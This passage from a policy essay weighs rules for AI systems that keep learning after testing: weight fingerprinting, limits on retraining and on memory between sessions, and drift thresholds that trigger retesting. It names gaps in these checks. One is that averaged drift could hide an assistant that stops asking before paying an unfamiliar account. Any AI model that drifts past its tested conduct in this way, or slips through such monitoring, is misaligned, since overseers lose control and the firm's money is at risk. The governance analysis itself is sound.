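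Freezing the weights after testing looks like the clearest limit to set on learning. An inspector with access could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights in use with that of the version that passed the tests. If Byrnes is right, freezing them would also rule out the kind of learning he fears most. But it would have made no difference in *The Memory Trap*, where the weights never changed.

A simple ban on changing weights during use would also misclassify some existing methods. It would prohibit end-to-end test-time training, which discards its weight changes when the document ends, but allow cartridges, which can last for years and leave the weights unchanged.

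The rule would also have to address retraining. Few people would call training a new model every six months continual learning, but Agent-2 in *AI 2027* gets new weights every day. A treaty could require a full set of safety tests before each update, which would make daily updates impractical as long as the tests took weeks.

A stricter rule could ban all memory between sessions. It would prevent harmless notes from causing trouble later, but companies already sell assistants with memory, and removing it would be unpopular. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours the milder approach of finding ways to make learning through text more attractive to developers than learning through weights. People could then read what a system had kept, although the narrow notes in Liang and colleagues' experiment show that reading isn't enough.

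The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that passed its tests, and retesting it if it drifts further. This wouldn't require anyone to define continual learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in a model's behaviour were a better guide to what it had forgotten than changes in its weights, which suggests measuring drift in behaviour. Even then, an average could hide an important change. An accounting firm's assistant might answer almost every question as it did when it was tested, but no longer ask before paying an unfamiliar account.
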